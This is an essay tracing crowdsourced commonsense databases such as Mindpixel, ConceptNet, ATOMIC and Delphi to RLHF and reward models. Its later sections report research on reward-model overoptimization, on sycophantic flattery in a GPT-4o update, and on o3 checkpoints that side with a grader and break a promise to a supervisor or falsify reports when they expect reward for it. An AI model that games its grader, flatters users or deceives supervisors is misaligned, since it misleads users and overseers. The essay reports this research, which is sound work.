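The argument began on 29 June, when Molloy forwarded the press release about GAC to the Extropians mailing list, whose members hoped to use technology to overcome human limits. The release announced that the artificial personality would take the MMPI-2, a standard psychological test for adults. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, replied that calling Mindpixel an AI project was "an abuse of the term". In a second message, he put it on the intellectual level of a sack of nails. He argued that if one person entered that it is friendly to help humans, and another that it is friendly to turn them into sawdust, GAC would not detect the contradiction. Molloy soon agreed and apologized for raising the subject.

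The sawdust example leaves out the voting, since 20 people would presumably have rejected the second statement. But Yudkowsky was right that nothing in the database connected the two statements. Only a program that had learned from both could connect them.

After McKinstry joined the list at the start of July, Yudkowsky argued more carefully that GAC would remain a "frozen picture", no more intelligent than an image file of the Mona Lisa, until it could use its pixels to predict new ones. McKinstry answered that a random sample of a picture contains information about the missing parts, so a network with millions of examples could estimate the rest.

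Yudkowsky's criticism was fair to Mindpixel as it stood in 2001, because McKinstry had shown no such predictions. McKinstry was right about the principle, since reward models do predict people's judgments of answers that nobody has rated. But he underestimated what the network would need to know beforehand. At six words each, 50,000 mindpixels come to 300,000 words, about as much text as three novels, and his network would have had to learn English from them as well as common sense. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) studied reward models that had already learned from a great deal of ordinary text, and even these did barely better than chance until they had about 2,000 comparisons.

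Yudkowsky also doubted that the database would make a good fitness test. He thought it would be useful chiefly for evolving another copy of GAC, and compared it to an image of the Mona Lisa, which cannot help you evolve Leonardo da Vinci or even good pictures in general. A program gets a perfect score on Mindpixel's test by agreeing with the public about everything, and the test cannot reward any improvement beyond that. Comparisons between answers can, because people can often recognize an answer better than any they could write, but only until people can no longer tell which answer is better.

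Eugene Leitl criticized Mindpixel's true/false format, writing, "Hard edges don't give you a useful fitness gradient." McKinstry mentioned the database's continuous scale, but he could also have pointed out that a score totaled across 50,000 questions already rises in very small steps. Later practice has mostly gone against Leitl. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, every label was a binary choice of one answer over the other, and the reward models still learned smooth scores from these labels.

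Leitl's worry does apply at the beginning. A program that cannot read English will get about half the questions right whatever it does, so no small change reliably raises its score. RLHF avoids this problem by starting with a model that can already write.

Robert Bradbury, the critic who had complained about producing an "average" human, wanted to know what people with a high reputation know, and suggested building trust and reputation into the system. McKinstry said he wanted this too, but that he had 40,000 normal people, not 40,000 PhDs. Each view has proved right for some tasks. Ordinary annotators were good enough to teach models to follow instructions, but harder work has needed specialists.

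Brian Atkins, the institute's director, asked whether evolving a large population of programs, which would take far more computing power than running one, meant waiting until 2030 or later. McKinstry expected networks much simpler than the brain to be enough, given the right data, and said that nothing interesting had happened in AI before large collections of text became available. "A big corpus makes a big difference!" he wrote. He was right about the data, but the models that eventually worked were enormous and required computers that nobody had in 2001. Those models arrived somewhat sooner than Atkins feared, partly because their developers adjusted one network step by step instead of evolving a population.

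Atkins also granted that a network might learn to answer questions it had never seen, but thought the result would be at most "some kind of advanced search engine". That was a reasonable guess about a network trained only on yes/no answers, but wrong as a general limit on what prediction can achieve. Models first trained to predict text now write software and prove theorems.

McKinstry did not get much further with the plan. Mitchell Porter, who studied McKinstry's blog after his death, thought McKinstry had eventually wanted to index the statements in seven dimensions, in line with his theory of the brain. Porter found no convincing argument for the number seven.

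### Why a hard search finds the score's mistakes

The most serious problem with artificial thoughts may have been that the search had no way to correct a bad score for a sentence, which nobody on the list raised. McKinstry compared the search to IBM's chess computer, which examined millions of moves a second to find the best one. But a chess computer can correct a bad evaluation by looking further ahead, because the rules of chess determine who has won.

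Suppose one random string in a million is a sensible, true sentence, and the network mistakenly gives a strong score to one piece of nonsense in 10,000. If it scores 100 million strings, it will select about 100 sensible sentences and 10,000 pieces of nonsense. About 99 percent of its "artificial thoughts" would then be garbage, even though it correctly rejected 99.99 percent of the nonsense. The real error rate would probably have been worse, because the network would have been trained on sentences that people typed, which look very different from random strings.

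Developers today use a similar search with a much better source of candidates. In best-of-n sampling, a language model writes n answers to the same request, a reward model scores them, and the developer keeps the highest-scoring one. This requires no further training of the language model. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) describes the method as widely used.

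A larger n means a harder search. Researchers measure how hard by the divergence between the selected answers and the model's usual ones. This is the average, over selected answers, of the logarithm of how much likelier selection made them. To calculate it, let u be the share of the model's possible answers that score below a given answer. Without selection, every value of u from 0 to 1 is equally likely. The best of n answers has the density n × uⁿ⁻¹, because the other n − 1 answers must all score lower. For that answer the average of ln u is −1/n, so

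divergence = ln n + (n − 1) × (−1/n) = ln n − (n − 1)/n

The unit is the nat, which is like the bit but uses the natural logarithm. Four samples give 0.6 nats, 1,000 give 5.9 and 60,000 give 10.0. The formula assumes that no two answers have the same score.

Gao and colleagues wanted to know what happens to the real quality of the answers as n grows. Asking people about so many answers would have cost too much, so a large "gold" reward model took the place of people. It labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used most of these labels to train smaller reward models. They then selected answers by the smaller models' scores and checked them against the gold model. If d is the square root of the divergence, the gold score followed

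R = d(α − βd)

where α and β depend on the reward model. The score rises at first, peaks at d = α/2β and then falls. At four times the divergence of the peak, it is back where it started. The table shows the curve for α = 1 and β = 0.25, which are illustrative values.

| Answers sampled | Divergence (nats) | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 0.83 |
| 148 | 4.0 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 0.95 |
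| 60,000 | 10.0 | 0.66 |
| 24 million | 16.0 | 0 |

The researchers chose the formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then successfully predicted the results at n = 60,000. Larger reward models and more comparisons generally gave better results.

Random error explains only part of this. If a score is the true quality plus random error of equal variance, the highest-scoring of 1,000 answers will look about 4.6 standard deviations of true quality better than average, but half of that is luck and the real improvement is about 2.3. When quality and error both follow bell curves, though, a higher score still means a better answer on average, so selecting for higher scores would never make real quality fall on average.

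A fall requires a different kind of error, such as rare answers with scores that are far too high. If one answer in 10,000 has such a score, a developer who samples four answers will almost never see one. A developer who samples 1,000 has about a 10 percent chance of finding one, and a developer who samples 60,000 is nearly certain to. When the sample includes such an answer, the reward model will choose it over every good answer.

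Reinforcement learning led to the same rise and fall, with a slightly different formula. The usual penalty for drifting far from the original model did not help much in these experiments. It had about the same effect as stopping training early, though Gao and colleagues warned that this result might depend on their settings. Methods that train directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model, also have this problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) successfully fits the reinforcement-learning formula to them.

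One weakness of the 2022 experiments is that the gold model only imitated people. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) avoids this by using school mathematics problems, which have known answers. Accuracy under ordinary best-of-n still rose and then fell as n grew. It kept improving under a more cautious selection method, based on the idea that reward models make their worst mistakes on unfamiliar answers. Sriraman and Block also propose a variant and prove that it eliminates this failure when the aim is to win head-to-head comparisons.

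How far a developer can safely search also depends on the number of human judgments. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, found that the achievable improvement grows roughly as

√min(ln M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the divergence. Once K passes about ln M, further searching brings no benefit and may do harm. They derived the rule from a simplified model and then tested it with up to 300,000 comparisons, again with a large reward model in place of people. It accounted for 97 to 99 percent of the variation.

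Because of the logarithm, adding data helps mainly when the starting corpus is small. If the same rule applied to true/false votes, which nobody has tested, expanding Mindpixel from 1.5 million items to the billion that McKinstry wanted would have raised the achievable improvement by only about a fifth.

### Sycophancy

A perfect reward model would still reproduce the faults in people's judgments. People like answers that agree with them, so training on their votes can make a model sycophantic, flattering users or telling them what they want to hear. Sharma and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, reported in 2023 that agreement with the user's views was among the best predictors of which answer people preferred. People and reward models both sometimes chose a well-written sycophantic answer over a correct one.

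The best-known case came in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, within days of its release. The new version flattered users and encouraged their anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, and that this had weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. Small trials had suggested that users liked the new version, but some of the company's expert testers had thought its behavior was slightly off. This is one company's account of a training run with several changes, so it doesn't show how much the votes contributed.

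Mindpixel was less exposed to this problem because its voters judged general statements, such as "water is wet", which can hardly flatter the reader. But a chatbot's user often votes on a reply to their own opinion or plan.

### Reward-seeking

McKinstry would have counted the project a complete success when a program passed his yes/no test. But a program could get the same passing score by sharing people's beliefs or by learning which answers the test rewarded. These two kinds of program would differ only when the test rewarded something people did not want.

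In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) created such conflicts in language models. They define "reward-seeking" as a model's tendency to base its behavior on what it believes its grader (any process that scores its output) rewards. They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. In one copy's documents, the grader favored one style of computer code and the developer's leadership favored another. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. If each copy then wrote code in the style its grader supposedly favored, the model was following the grader rather than the developer.

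Stating the grader's preference in a prompt would have been less reliable, because a capable model might recognize the test. The researchers first checked their method on three models they had trained to please the grader, the users or the leadership. The method identified the right target in most cases, though the model trained to please users slightly favored the grader in three of four sets of tasks.

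They then examined four stages of a training run for OpenAI's o3 model. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions sided with the grader more than earlier ones did. Results changed much less for conflicts that did not involve the grader, such as those between users and leadership.

Another experiment concerned honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but then needed the tool to finish its task.

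| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing the task | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version was more honest than the earlier one when it believed honesty would be rewarded, but far less honest when it believed the opposite. A developer who tested it only under the first belief would have concluded that training had improved it. A second test, on falsifying reports, showed the same pattern.

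These versions of o3 had no safety training, so the percentages do not apply to the model OpenAI released. The invented documents also described an automatic code grader, not human raters, and nearly all the tests involved programming. Reward-seeking may therefore be weaker in a model trained mainly on people's preferences, or may take a different form, such as sycophancy.

The researchers also tested models that others had trained to cheat on coding tests. In OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, this training raised the average shift toward the grader's preferred style from 33 to 86 percentage points. The same kind of training raised the shift in Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, only from 2 to 15 points.

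## Which later datasets and methods descend from these projects

ConceptNet has documented descendants. Researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI used it in work on motives and manners, and in 2021 they trained a model to judge everyday conduct. RLHF developed separately, from work on training robots and game-playing programs, and its main papers cite none of the four commonsense projects.

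### Wants and goals in the old data

The older projects collected some statements about what people want, since a program can't make much sense of behavior without such information. *The Open Mind Common Sense Project*, an essay on the site Writings by Ray Kurzweil, describes common sense as the ability to reason about "our ordinary goals and concerns". ConceptNet has several relations for goals and desires. "Desires" links a person or animal to something it typically wants, such as love. "MotivatedByGoal" links an action to the reason for it, as when people compete to win. "CausesDesire" links a circumstance to the wish it produces.

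These links are general claims about people. They might help a program infer why somebody is filling a kettle, but they don't direct it to help or specify what it should do when two people want different things.

*ATOMIC* (Sap, Le Bras and colleagues, 2018) estimates that links about causes, consequences and motives make up about 1 percent of ConceptNet. That figure understates how much Open Mind's volunteers wrote about these subjects, because Wiktionary supplied most of the network. If hardly any of these links came from Wiktionary, they would make up about 7 percent of the links from other sources (210,000 of 2.9 million, rather than of all 21 million).

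The game Common Consensus collected goals directly. MIT Media Lab's *CommonConsensus* explains that software assistants need to recognize a user's goal from their actions and then plan steps toward it. Rodosthenous and Michael, in *A Hybrid Approach to Commonsense Knowledge Acquisition*, report that the designers modeled the game on *Family Feud*, an American television show in which contestants guess the most popular answers to survey questions. A test run with a few players produced about 550 different answers. Such a game checks an answer by whether other players also give it, so it favors goals that people expect others to have.

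*Human Goal Network*, about another MIT Media Lab project, describes mining goals that people had already written down, using to-do lists, how-to sites, commonsense databases and 43things, a website where users listed their ambitions. The team looked for the most popular, controversial and concealed goals. Collecting these goals is closer to value learning than collecting ConceptNet's links, since many of the goals were things people wanted for themselves. But the team planned to use the results for understanding language and recognizing plans, and did not propose using them to reward a program.

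### ATOMIC and COMET

ATOMIC consists almost entirely of a kind of knowledge that is scarce in ConceptNet. Sap and colleagues took 24,313 short events, such as "PersonX pays PersonY a compliment", from sources that included stories, books and Wiktionary's idioms. For each event, Mechanical Turk workers, who earned over $12 an hour, typed answers to questions about why X did it, what X had to do first, and what X and others would feel or want afterwards. This produced 877,108 if-then statements. Other workers checked a sample and accepted 86.2 percent.

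Sap and colleagues cite both Cyc and ConceptNet. They asked people for commonsense knowledge because text leaves out much of what everyone knows, and Havasi and colleagues asked volunteers for the same reason. Sap and colleagues chose free text because fixed categories take time to learn and limit what people can express. Singh had a similar fear about templates.

ATOMIC did not reuse the older statements, however. ATOMIC reports that, with its relations matched to ConceptNet's as closely as possible, the overlap was highest for wants, at 7 percent, and zero for personal attributes. Only 0.42 percent of its events, or about 100, appeared in OpenCyc. Differences in wording probably explain part of the low overlap, but ATOMIC is mostly new material.

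*COMET* (Bosselut, Rashkin and colleagues, 2019), by contrast, did inherit data. The researchers started with GPT, an early OpenAI language model already trained to predict text. They trained one version on ATOMIC and another on 100,000 ConceptNet statements, all of which came from Singh's project, Open Mind. Given "mango" and "is a", the model had to produce a suitable ending, such as "fruit". Singh had dismissed McKinstry's idea of training a neural network on such a database.

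Workers on Mechanical Turk judged 91.7 percent of the ConceptNet version's statements correct. About 59 percent of its statements were not in the training data, although some only shortened an existing one, as when "doctors can save person life" became "doctors can save life". On ATOMIC, workers accepted 77.5 percent of the model's first-choice answers, compared with 86.2 percent of answers that people had written. The gap was small enough to suggest that a model could take over part of the writing.

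### Stereotypes in ConceptNet

COMET inherited ConceptNet's faults too. In *Lawyers are Dishonest?* (2021), Mehrabi, Zhou and colleagues took statements about groups defined by origin, religion, gender or profession, turned them into sentences, and used classifiers to label their tone as positive, negative or neutral. Some groups had far more negative statements than others. The University of Southern California, where much of the team worked, reported that 3.4 percent of the statements in ConceptNet were biased, compared with 38.6 percent in GenericsKB, a collection of general statements extracted from text.

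These percentages are rough because a tone classifier can't distinguish a stereotype from an unpleasant truth. But the comparison suggests that asking people was not the main source of the problem.

ConceptNet's scoring could not filter out prejudice, because people repeat shared prejudices as readily as facts like "dogs are animals". Speer's later filtering of slurs would not have caught "lawyers are dishonest", which contains no offensive word. Mehrabi and colleagues found similar patterns in COMET's output. Removing the biased statements before training reduced the bias but also made the model perform worse.

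### Models as authors and people as judges

In *Symbolic Knowledge Distillation* (2021), West and colleagues gave OpenAI's language model GPT-3 examples from an expanded version of ATOMIC and had it write about 6.5 million new commonsense statements. People labeled roughly 10,000 of these as acceptable or not. The researchers trained a second model, which they called a critic, to predict those labels and used it to filter the rest.

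The strictest filter left about 2.5 million statements. People accepted 96.4 percent of a sample of these, compared with 86.8 percent for the human-written collection. A model trained on the filtered statements did better than GPT-3 at commonsense inference, although it was a hundredth of the size.

The critic scored statements, much as a reward model scores answers. Under Mindpixel's rule of 20 judgments per item, 6.5 million statements would have required 130 million votes. Open Mind Commons and Cycorp's FACTory had already asked people to judge program-generated statements, but those programs could only recombine what their databases contained, whereas GPT-3 had learned from a large part of the web. People were still essential as judges because GPT-3's unfiltered statements were less reliable than those that people wrote.

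### From wants to approval

For *Social Chemistry 101*, Forbes, Hwang and colleagues (2020) collected 104,000 one-sentence situations, mostly from an advice column, a set of short stories and two Reddit forums where people confess things or ask whether they have behaved badly. Workers on Mechanical Turk wrote one to five "rules of thumb" for each situation, such as "It is rude to run a blender at 5am". The researchers told them to explain the basics of acceptable conduct as they would to a five-year-old. The workers produced 292,000 rules, which the researchers describe as norms of English-speaking North America.

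The collection records some moral conflicts. One example is a person punching a friend who stole from them, where one rule is that it is unacceptable to injure a person and another is that it is OK to want revenge. Workers also labeled each rule for legality, social pressure and how many people would probably agree with it.

That last label is one person's guess about public opinion, whereas Mindpixel counted votes. Social Chemistry does have 50 people's labels for each of 400 rules, about one in 730. *How Inclusively do LMs Perceive Social and Moral Norms?* (2025) uses this subset to study disagreement. The public dataset omits the annotators' demographics, so the researchers had to request them from its creators.

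Forbes and colleagues cite ATOMIC but not Cyc, Open Mind, Mindpixel or ConceptNet. Their models could generally write a relevant rule for a new situation, but had trouble when the rule also had to match a specified degree of social pressure or agreement.

### Delphi

In *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021) used this material to train Delphi, a model that answers questions about everyday conduct. Delphi classified killing a bear as wrong, killing a bear to save a child as okay, and killing a bear to please a child as wrong. Its training collection, the Commonsense Norm Bank, has 1.67 million examples, 87 percent of them from Social Chemistry.

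The number of separate human judgments is much smaller, because a program made several examples from each one by turning statements into questions, adding details of the situation and reversing verdicts. For example, it used "It is kind to protect the feelings of others" to make "It is rude to protect the feelings of others", with "no" as the correct response. Reversing verdicts was an easy way to get false statements, which Open Mind's volunteers had seldom written.

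The journal version, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025), reports that Delphi matched crowdworkers' judgments on new examples 92.8 percent of the time, compared with 79.5 percent for GPT-4. The comparison favors Delphi because it had trained on the same kind of question, while GPT-4 received no examples. GPT-3's score rose from 60.2 to 82.8 percent with 30 examples, so much of its initial shortfall probably came from having no examples of the sort of answer the test required.

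Delphi is only loosely connected to the older projects. Its developers started with UNICORN, a language model further trained on six commonsense tests, including SocialIQA. *Towards an Atlas of Cultural Commonsense for Machine Reasoning* (2020) notes that knowledge from ATOMIC improved performance on SocialIQA. This indirectly links ATOMIC to Delphi, but Jiang and colleagues do not list ConceptNet among the sources of the training data. A later hybrid version used COMET to infer the likely motives and effects of an action before judging it. The published example uses ATOMIC's kinds of inference rather than Open Mind's.

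The researchers put Delphi online, and visitors sent it more than four million questions. Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality* reports that Delphi approved of spending $15 million on Christmas presents for one's children but called spending $15 billion wasteful. Visitors also got it to make racist and pro-genocide statements, and within days the site carried a disclaimer.

Delphi's developers tested it for bias by combining 38 human rights with 213 groups of people, as in "Poor people have the right to own property". Delphi rejected 1.3 percent of these statements overall, but about 6 percent of those about economic groups such as poor or homeless people. The overall rate fell to 0.2 percent when the statements said "should have the right", so some of the rejections may have reflected rights that people lack in practice. Retraining Delphi with corrected answers to 78,131 of the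 visitors' questions lowered the rate for the original wording from 1.3 to 0.7 percent.

Delphi still had cultural gaps. For example, it labeled eating with the left hand as normal in India, where many people find it offensive. Most of the people who contributed to its training data were educated white Americans.

### The dispute over Delphi

Talat, Blix and colleagues argue in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language* (2022) that training models to make ethical judgments is mistaken, however accurate the models become. They made the same case in an earlier version, *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021), soon after Delphi's release.

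Delphi's developers presented it as describing moral views, not prescribing them. Talat and colleagues object that a system that outputs "It's wrong" is issuing a moral judgment, whatever its makers intend. In 2025 Jiang and colleagues described Delphi more narrowly, as predicting the judgments of participants in the United States. They wrote that they do not necessarily endorse those judgments and that the model is not ready to guide anyone's decisions.

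That is a good answer for a research tool, since predicting a vote doesn't mean siding with the majority. It is less convincing for some of Delphi's uses. Jiang and colleagues had it choose the most morally positive sentences for a story generator, and other researchers used it to keep game-playing programs from taking harmful actions. There, the predicted opinions became the standard for another program's behavior. A verdict such as "It's wrong" also omits how many people disagree, which Mindpixel's value would have shown.

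Talat and colleagues also object to averaging moral judgments. When a crowd guesses the weight of an ox, the average can come very close to the truth because the ox has an actual weight. They consider it a category error to treat morality the same way, and point to prejudice against Roma people, which is the majority view in some parts of Europe.

Jiang and colleagues accept that a majority can be prejudiced. They draw on the philosopher John Rawls, who in 1951 proposed looking for patterns in many people's moral judgments and later argued that principles of justice must correct those judgments. Their hybrid version therefore combines Delphi's predictions with ten moral rules from the philosopher Bernard Gert, such as the rule against killing. It did 3.7 percent better on questions that visitors had designed to make Delphi fail and 2 percent worse on ordinary ones. By adding the rules, the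 researchers concede much of the objection, because somebody has to choose the rules and the crowd's votes cannot determine that choice.

The objection about accountability is harder to answer. Unlike a person, Delphi cannot defend a moral judgment or change its mind, and the crowdworkers who supplied the judgments have no control over how it uses them. The hybrid version does show which rules and predictions led to a verdict, so a user can at least see what to dispute.

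Talat and colleagues would prefer to build in specific protections, as carmakers install seat belts without teaching cars ethics. This makes sense for a program with a narrow job but is less useful for a general chatbot, whose users ask whether to report a colleague or forgive a parent. Even refusing to answer such questions reflects a view about what a machine should do. Researchers still draw on datasets and models from this line of work. *Beyond Right and Wrong* (2026), on social reasoning in language models, cites Social Chemistry and Delphi.

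### Where RLHF came from

RLHF descends from projects in which people reacted to what a program did. In 2001 Isbell, Shelton and colleagues described Cobot, a program that ran in LambdaMOO, a text-based online community. Cobot started conversations and made remarks, and members rewarded or punished it. In five months it received 3,171 rewards and punishments from 254 people and learned some of their preferences. The researchers had already rewarded a program with human judgments while McKinstry was still planning to do so, though they used far fewer judgments.

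One of Cobot's creators, Peter Stone, later worked with Bradley Knox on TAMER ("training an agent manually via evaluative reinforcement"). A person watched a program play Tetris and pressed keys to signal approval or disapproval. The program learned to predict these signals and chose the moves it expected the person to like. Within three games it was clearing dozens of lines. The best automatic methods of the time eventually cleared hundreds of thousands of lines per game, but they needed far more games to learn. TAMER's learned prediction of approval resembles the reward models later used to train AI on human feedback.

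TAMER had other connections to the commonsense projects. Knox and Stone worked at the University of Texas at Austin, in the same city as Cycorp. They presented TAMER in 2009 at a conference on knowledge capture, where Singh and Barry had presented their story-collection work in 2003. They also built on experiments at the MIT Media Lab, where Open Mind was based, in which people trained a simulated robot to bake a cake. But TAMER took its methods from reinforcement learning and did not use a database of commonsense statements.

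The use of comparisons came from research on preference-based reinforcement learning. In 2011 Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag had a program show an expert pairs of behaviors, learn a score from the expert's choices, and use the score to find new behaviors to show. Christiano and colleagues wrote in 2017 that they followed the same basic approach. Their main changes were to use deep neural networks and to show people clips of a second or two instead of complete attempts. They collected about 100 times as many comparisons as the earlier work, with less than ten times the human effort.

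Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues applied the method to a language model in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019). Annotators chose the best of four continuations or summaries. About 5,000 choices were enough to teach the model to continue stories in a more cheerful or descriptive style. With 60,000 choices, a summarization model mostly learned to copy whole sentences, because annotators checking for accuracy could quickly see that a copied sentence was correct. InstructGPT followed in 2022, after OpenAI had improved its methods for summaries.

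The TAMER paper, the 2017 paper on comparisons, Ziegler and colleagues' paper and the InstructGPT paper cite no papers about Cyc, Open Mind, Mindpixel or ConceptNet. The closest thing to a public web project cited in the 2017 paper is Picbreeder, a site where visitors evolved pictures by choosing the ones they liked. It resembles McKinstry's example of evolving a copy of the Mona Lisa, except that Picbreeder's visitors had no original to copy.

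Researchers don't cite everything they have read, so these lists can't prove that nobody knew of the older projects. One possible link is Yudkowsky, who attacked Mindpixel in 2001 and later became an important influence on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. Christiano and colleagues cite that book for the danger of giving machines the wrong goals. But Yudkowsky had rejected McKinstry's method, so he could have passed on a concern about goals without the idea of training a program with the public's votes.

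By 2022 OpenAI had tested InstructGPT, a model trained on human feedback, on HellaSwag, a commonsense test from the University of Washington group. In HellaSwag, a model has to choose the sensible continuation of an everyday scene. Training on human feedback lowered the score at first, but the developers recovered the loss by mixing in more of the original training on ordinary text.

### How much common sense came from pretraining

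That result fits other evidence that language models get most of their common sense from pretraining, the initial stage in which they learn to predict text. Several of the experiments measured what a particular component contributed.

| Model | Ingredient | Score without it | Score with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMET, ConceptNet version | Pretraining on ordinary text | 83.5% | 91.7% |
| COMET, ATOMIC version, ten answers per question | Pretraining on ordinary text | 49.5% | 56.5% |
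| Delphi | UNICORN's extra commonsense training | 93.3% | 93.5% |
| Delphi | The last 99.9 percent of the training examples | 86.9% | 93.2% |

The first row understates the effect of pretraining, because a model can score well by staying close to its training data. Pretraining raised the share of COMET's statements that were new from 36 to 59 percent. For example, the training data mentioned mangoes only once, in a statement that they are used for salsa. The pretrained model generated the statement that a mango is a fruit, while the model without pretraining generated the statement that it is a spice, which is plausible given only the salsa example. On ATOMIC, Bosselut and colleagues found that a pretrained model with a tenth of the data did about as well as one without pretraining did with all of it.

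Delphi needed even less data. It reached 86.9 percent accuracy with about 1,400 examples, a thousandth of its training set, and the other 1.4 million or so added about six points. A model could hardly learn a whole society's manners from 1,400 examples, so Delphi must have learned most of them before this training, which mainly taught it to express them as verdicts.

The model learned from text first, and then learned from a small set of human statements how to use what it had learned. Lenat had expected the hand-written statements to come first. The older projects' sentences can't have made up much of the training text. Even if GPT-3's training text included all 700,000 Open Mind sentences, at eight words each they would make up about 0.002 percent of it.

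Models acquired this knowledge gradually. In 2019 Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues hid a word in Open Mind sentences and asked BERT, a language model from Google, to fill it in. Its first guess was right 19 percent of the time. The test was strict, since several words often fit, but Open Mind still contained much that BERT could not supply. By 2023 GPT-4 scored 95.3 percent on HellaSwag, about the same as people. Tests of this kind are now too easy to separate the best models.

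Models are still weaker on what people seldom write down, or write mainly in languages with little text online. The survey of everyday norms in 90 societies found that models underestimate how much customs vary. Asking people directly is still useful for this kind of knowledge, for the same reason it was useful to Open Mind.

Lenat thought that knowledge from text would not be enough. In *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, published a few weeks before his death in 2023, he and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus listed 16 abilities that a trustworthy system needs, such as explaining its conclusions, weighing arguments on both sides and keeping track of context. They proposed that Cyc check a language model's statements for contradictions and generate large numbers of true but obvious statements for models to train on. A language model could also suggest new assertions for Cyc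 and translate English into Cyc's logic.

They did not test the combination. Models have since become much better at explanation and deduction without Cyc, which weakens the argument that models need it for those abilities. The proposal to check statements with Cyc is stronger, because a person can trace a conclusion through its logical steps. But Cyc can check a claim only if it has the relevant assertions and a person or program has translated the claim correctly. If a language model does the translating, the check can miss its mistakes.
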